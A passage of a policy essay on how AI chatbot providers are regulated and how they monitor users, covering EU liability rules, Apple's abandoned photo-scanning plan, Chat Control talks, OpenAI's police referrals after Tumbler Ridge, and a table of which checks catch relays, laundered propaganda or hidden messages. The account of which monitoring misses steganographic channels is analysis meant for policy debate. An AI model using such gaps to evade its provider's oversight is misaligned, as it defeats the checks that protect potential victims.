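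A chatbot that translates a letter or disguises the style of a complaint fails the third condition of Article 4 because the user wants the text modified. A provider could reply that the user ordered the change and that a machine made it automatically. But the Act's preamble allows technical changes during transmission only if they leave the information intact, as compressing a file does, whereas a translation replaces every word.

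That wouldn't make the provider responsible for every threat it translated, any more than a human interpreter is. But without the exemption, a court would have to examine what the provider knew and did. An AI provider may also know more than Cox did. When OpenAI matched posts on X to text that one user had obtained from ChatGPT, it had evidence of what a particular account was doing. Sotomayor's reasoning would make it risky to keep serving such a user, but under the majority's rule, knowledge alone still wouldn't make the provider liable for the user's copyright infringement.

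The *Cox* ruling also leaves open how far an AI provider is responsible for its model's own words, because Cox's network never wrote anything. In *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox*, the lawyer Magnani predicts "profound implications" for generative AI companies. The ruling should help them when a user infringes. But if someone pastes in a novel and asks for a French version, a court may first have to decide whether the user or the company made the copy.

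European regulators have answered only part of the question. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties on risk management and audits, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Digital Services Act's definition of a search engine, which covers services that search, in principle, all websites and return results in any format. The Next Web reported that the designation applies to the parts of ChatGPT that retrieve information, but not to ordinary conversation. It argued that classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have implied that OpenAI was merely hosting other people's content when the model answered.

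The designation doesn't settle which liability exemption applies, if any, because the Act doesn't clearly assign search engines to one. Before the decision, Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the three categories: mere conduit, caching (keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery), or hosting. Chatbots are also hard to place in the existing categories according to an article in Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law website.

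The classification also affects whether a government may order a provider to search for conduit use. Article 8 protects only intermediary services from a general duty to monitor. If ordinary conversation with a chatbot is not an intermediary service, a European government could require the provider to monitor every conversation without breaching Article 8, although EU guarantees of privacy and free expression might still prevent this. The nurse could then have less protection when she asks a chatbot to rewrite her memo than when she stores it with a cloud company.

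## Scanning private conversations

Article 8 stops European governments from ordering a network company to monitor everybody, but the company may still choose to do so. The longest dispute over whether companies should is about images of child sexual abuse. Apple's part in it is unusually well documented because in August 2021 the company published a detailed plan for scanning its customers' photos, which it never carried out.

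### Apple's plan to check photos on the phone

Apple proposed client-side scanning to find known abuse images among the photos that people back up to iCloud, its online storage. The customer's own device would check the photos, instead of Apple's servers, so that Apple would learn nothing about most people's pictures.

A program called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a short code, or hash, based on how the picture looked. A resized copy would normally get the same code as the original. The phone would compare the code with those of images that child-protection organisations had confirmed as abuse, then upload the encrypted result with the photo. Apple's servers could open the results only when an account had 30 matches. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, explains that Apple would then run a second, independent hash to reject innocent pictures doctored to cause false matches.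 Finally, employees would look at low-resolution copies of the remaining pictures.

Apple would use only codes supplied by organisations in more than one country, to keep governments from adding other pictures to the list. SlashGear's *Apple CSAM Detection Failsafe System Explained* gives photos of anti-government symbols as an example of such pictures.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. It had tried NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary images and got three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a rate about 33 times worse, one in a million. If false matches are independent, a library of *n* photos will contain λ = *n* / 1,000,000 of them on average, and the chance of at least 30 is

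P = e^(−λ) × (λ³⁰/30! + λ³¹/31! + λ³²/32! + …)

Someone with 10,000 photos has about a 1% chance of at least one false match, so a system that reported people after a single match would falsely accuse many people. If the system requires 30 matches before reporting someone, the chance of falsely reporting them stays below one in a trillion, even if they have five million photos.

Real photos aren't independent. A parent may take twenty nearly identical pictures of a baby in the bath, and if one happened to match, the others might too. The second hash and the human reviewers were meant to catch such cases. The high threshold also meant that Apple would not have reported an offender with 29 known images, or one whose images were all new.

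In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and other prominent cryptographers and security researchers objected that client-side scanning can fail, that people can evade it, and that governments and others can abuse it. Apple's calculations cover only accidental failure. A customer could easily have evaded the scan by turning off iCloud backup.

The risk of abuse is the most serious of these objections. A code doesn't show what picture it came from, so customers could not have checked what their phones were looking for. Apple's two-country rule would have stopped one government acting alone, but two governments could have cooperated, or one could have ordered Apple to change the rule. Abelson and colleagues also rejected supporters' claim that scanning on the device was a security feature. A phone holds plenty that its owner never sends to anyone, and only Apple's own policy would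 have limited the search to photos on their way to iCloud.

Apple postponed the plan within weeks and dropped it in December 2022, saying that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. It kept a separate feature, Communication Safety, which warns children about nude pictures in their messages. A reader quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) notes that this feature is for protecting children, not for catching adults who share abuse images. Programs that recognise nudity make many mistakes, as New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* warned when Apple announced the feature. But a mistaken warning on a child's phone does far less harm than a mistaken report to the police.

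### The case for scanning

Abuse images remain in private photo libraries when a company decides not to look for them. Each image records a crime against a real child, who may grow up knowing that strangers still trade copies. The people trading them have no reason to complain, and the child usually can't, so a company that waits for complaints, as AWS mostly does, will learn about very few of these images.

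Matching known images is also about as fair as a search of private material can be. Somebody has already confirmed what the picture shows, so the program doesn't have to interpret a conversation or guess anyone's motives. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, argued in November 2025 that the technology is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. AI companies find this material too. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one picture, so the total isn't a count of offenders. The center reviews the reports and passes them to the police.

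Scanning for known images leads investigators to people who have copies, but it does not reveal a child whose abuser took the first pictures last week. Many child-protection groups therefore also want companies to search for new images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Critics reply that companies should search only suspects' accounts. But the police often have no suspect until a scan identifies one, and a child who is being groomed may not realise there is anything to report.

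These are very good reasons, and anyone who opposes scanning should admit that some children will suffer without it. The case for scanning is weaker when a program has to interpret what it finds. To find new abuse images, it must estimate a stranger's age, and to find grooming, it must distinguish an abuser's friendly messages from an uncle's. Detecting conduit use would be harder still, because most of what people pass through a chatbot is legal.

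### The EU's temporary permission

EU privacy rules would normally prevent a messaging company from searching its users' private messages, but the EU has made a temporary exception for child abuse material. The EU renewed the exception in July 2026 while lawmakers worked on permanent rules, according to *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (CNA, 2026). It now lasts until 3 April 2028. It allows companies to scan messages but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo use the exception, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

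The exception was written for messages between people, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Still, the negotiations over the permanent rules are the best available record of how governments weigh the two sides.

The European Commission proposed those rules in 2022 and wanted them to cover encrypted messages too. Opponents call the plan "Chat Control". In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member governments, dropped the proposal to make companies scan everyone's messages. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes the positions a year later, based on a leaked German diplomatic cable. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament would let companies search only for known images, only among specific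 users, and only with prior approval. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Parliament wants a judge to give that approval.

By the summer, the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages alone. But a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that this would let companies check messages on the phone before encrypting them, the method Apple had abandoned. National ambassadors discussed the rules on 2 December, and the final round of talks is due on 8 December. Reuter thought a deal was far from certain. If the talks fail, the temporary exception continues.

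The governments argue that voluntary scanning is milder than compulsory scanning. That is true for the company, but the user has no more choice than before. Stefan von Raumer, the bar association's president, said that mass surveillance without suspicion is still incompatible with the rule of law when providers do it voluntarily. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists also signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer campaigns against the rules.

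The negotiators are deciding this without the most useful evidence. According to *Chat Control 2*, a post on a Swedish campaign site (Alexandersson, 2026), companies that scan under the exception must publish their number of matches, error rates and false positives from 1 February 2027. The Commission's evaluation is due a year later. Spain's representative told the other governments that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That shows the problem is large, but it doesn't measure how many innocent people a scan would flag. A German campaigner complained that the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning leaves unclear whether mass scanning is proportionate.

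### What AI providers read, keep and report

OpenAI has said more than most companies about how it monitors its users. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching among the tools that examine what people write and how they behave. When one of these tools flags something, trained reviewers with limited, confidential access read the surrounding conversation and may look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal.

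OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date. It reports child abuse material separately, to the American center.

Anthropic's classifiers and summaries work in a broadly similar way, and its reviewers read the exchanges cited in worrying reports. In 2025, its privacy rules allowed it to keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. At that time, both companies normally erased a consumer's deleted conversation within 30 days. A false alarm can therefore do lasting harm even if nobody acts on it, because a company may keep a deleted conversation for years instead of erasing it within a month.

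Governments can also request these records. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts, 620 for other information about users, and 28 in emergencies. That is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI sent far more to the authorities on its own initiative than governments requested, so its reporting rules affect more people than its rules on answering requests.

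### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people and injured 27 more in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). Over several days in June 2025, the attacker had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automatic system flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Managers decided against it, The Decoder reported, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company until after the shooting.

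O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would have referred the account under the new ones. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI found it only after the attacker's name became public.

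In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported. The province's privacy commissioner separately ordered the company to hand over documents about the case, and OpenAI is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

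Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have prevented a shooting in February. But it's hard to defend a system in which a dozen people discuss a danger and the only result is a closed account, which the user could replace the same day. The monitoring did bring the conversations to people's attention, so the company's failure, if it was one, was in how it responded.

A lower threshold brings in more people, and most people who describe violence to a chatbot, including those writing thrillers, will never hurt anyone. Al-Sibai wrote for the technology site Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI mentioned in 2025 that it might report users to the police. A year later, the company disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave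 no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the total is far too high or far too low.

Rijo describes a case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the information to the Brazilian government, and the man spent 54 days in custody. A court case may yet show that OpenAI saved the boy's life. The farmer denies guilt through his lawyer, who complains that OpenAI supplied his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts also stress the need to examine whole conversations. They have a point, because a violent sentence reads differently if ChatGPT had just asked for the next scene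 of a story.

Conduit use would make such referrals riskier still, because the user may not have written the message. The man who asks for a translation of "I know what time the children leave school" is passing on his friend's words. OpenAI's records would lead the police to him, and the friend might not have an account. A referral could still protect the former wife, but only if OpenAI made clear that it didn't know whose threat it was.

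### Ranking the checks by what they expose

A provider can check for conduit use in several ways. The table lists them by how much they expose about each person affected, from least to most.

| Check | What it exposes | Relays | Laundering layers | Hidden messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing settings | Nothing that anyone wrote | Blocks some, such as page fetching for anonymous visitors | No effect | No effect |
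| Counting requests | When and how much someone uses the service | Frequent or bulky exchanges | At most, a suspicious volume of rewriting | Almost none |
| Automatic reading of one conversation | The text, to a program | Requests whose wording gives them away | Requests that reveal a harmful purpose | Crude methods, such as invisible characters |
| Linking many accounts | Who uses the service, for what, and with whom | Accounts that pass messages to each other | One author behind many supposed voices | Repeated use of an imperfect scheme |
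| Human review | The text, to an employee | Confirms a suspicion | Confirms a suspicion, given outside evidence | Almost none without the key |

The first two rows of the table suit relays best, because a relay leaves traces in how an account behaves. Detecting laundering usually requires someone to compare texts. OpenAI needed both public posts and its own records to uncover the accounts behind the Burke Institute. Steganographic channels are hard to detect however much a provider inspects, so a provider that moved down the table in search of hidden messages would expose its customers more at each step and gain almost nothing.

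The order of the last two rows is debatable. Human review is worse for the individual customer, because an employee who reads about someone's divorce intrudes on that person more than a program does. But reviewers see only a tiny share of conversations, while a system that links accounts covers everyone and can reveal more than any single chat, so linking may well be worse for the public as a whole.

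### The privacy argument

Opponents of scanning argue that people who expect someone to read their words hold back things they have every right to say, and that a company or government will later use the scanner for other purposes. They also argue that stored text leaks and that detectors flag innocent people. If all this is true, scanning conversations generally for people using the service as a channel to others would probably do more harm than the relayed messages it caught.

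Abelson and colleagues rely on the first claim when they write that people's freedom to use their devices depends on feeling safe. Total usage figures don't show which questions people stopped asking, so the claim could be true even though people kept using ChatGPT in enormous numbers after learning that OpenAI scans it. The figures would miss the nurse who decides not to get help with her memo about falsified records. The claim is most convincing for people like her, who have a lot to lose, and much less convincing for someone who wants a recipe.

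The evidence from European politics is mixed on the claim about wider use. Governments have kept renewing a temporary exception, and several want the permanent version to cover more than known images. But they have also given up compulsory scanning of everyone, so a scheme can shrink. Expansion is technically easy, though. Apple could have searched for a different kind of picture by changing a list, and a provider whose monitor is a language model can change what it looks for by rewriting a few sentences of instructions.

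Stored text can also serve purposes that neither the provider nor its users chose. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve even ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. Almost none of those users were involved in the dispute. Keeping less text is a good response to the claim about leaks, but investigators need old records when they arrive months after a break-in, as Microsoft's did with SesameOp.

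False alarms can be extremely rare when a program compares pictures with a confirmed list and waits for 30 matches, as in Apple's design. No similar method is available for messages with unknown content, and when misuse is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Employees can correct many of them, but only by reading innocent people's conversations.

Supporters of scanning argue that running a second program over a conversation takes nothing away from the user, because the provider's computers already have to process every word for the model to reply. A postal service couldn't make the same argument, since it can deliver a letter without opening it.

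Scanning a chat with Claude does differ from opening a letter between two other people, but processing a text, keeping it and judging it are separate acts with separate risks. The nurse wants the model to process her memo. A thief or a court could get it from the provider afterwards only if the provider keeps it. If a program scores the memo as a likely theft of medical records and an employee opens it, the nurse comes under suspicion, which she was trying to avoid.

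Refusing within the conversation also requires a judgement, but nobody has to store the text or be told about it. If the model is wrong, the user loses a translation and can try elsewhere. A mistaken ban can lose someone years of work, and a mistaken referral to the police can get them jailed. The privacy argument is therefore weak against a model that declines an openly harmful request, but much stronger against a provider that stores everyone's conversations to search them for relays.

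### Detection with less to read

Some systems, such as Anthropic's Clio, let a provider learn about misuse while its staff read little or none of users' conversations. In Clio, a model summarises each conversation without identifying details, and the system groups the summaries by subject. It drops groups that are too small, names the rest and shows analysts these groups instead of the conversations.

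Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation had broken its rules, but the similarity between them revealed the network. Clio might detect a propaganda office that ordered comments in dozens of voices in the same way, but it would miss two people passing notes, because it discards small groups to protect such users. Before Anthropic can ban anyone, it has to trace a suspicious group back to particular accounts, which removes the protection that grouping gave those users.

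Under a zero-data-retention contract, the model can still refuse, a classifier can still stop an answer during the conversation, and the provider can still count requests. But the provider can't go back to the text later, as OpenAI did when it matched public posts to ChatGPT's output.

Private computing goes further and keeps the provider from seeing requests at all. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server is running software that Apple has published for outsiders to inspect. It then encrypts the request for that server, which answers it and deletes it. Apple designed the system so that its own staff can't read the request, even while the server is processing it.

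The model inside such a server still reads the text, so it can refuse to translate an open threat. A classifier could run there too, and block an answer without notifying anyone. If it sent reports to the provider, it would resemble the scanner in Apple's 2021 plan, although users could examine the published software. A provider that adopted private computing could no longer have people review conversations or compare texts across accounts, so it would lose its best chance of catching people who launder propaganda.

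Against a relay like SesameOp it would lose much less, because OpenAI couldn't read those encrypted orders in the first place.
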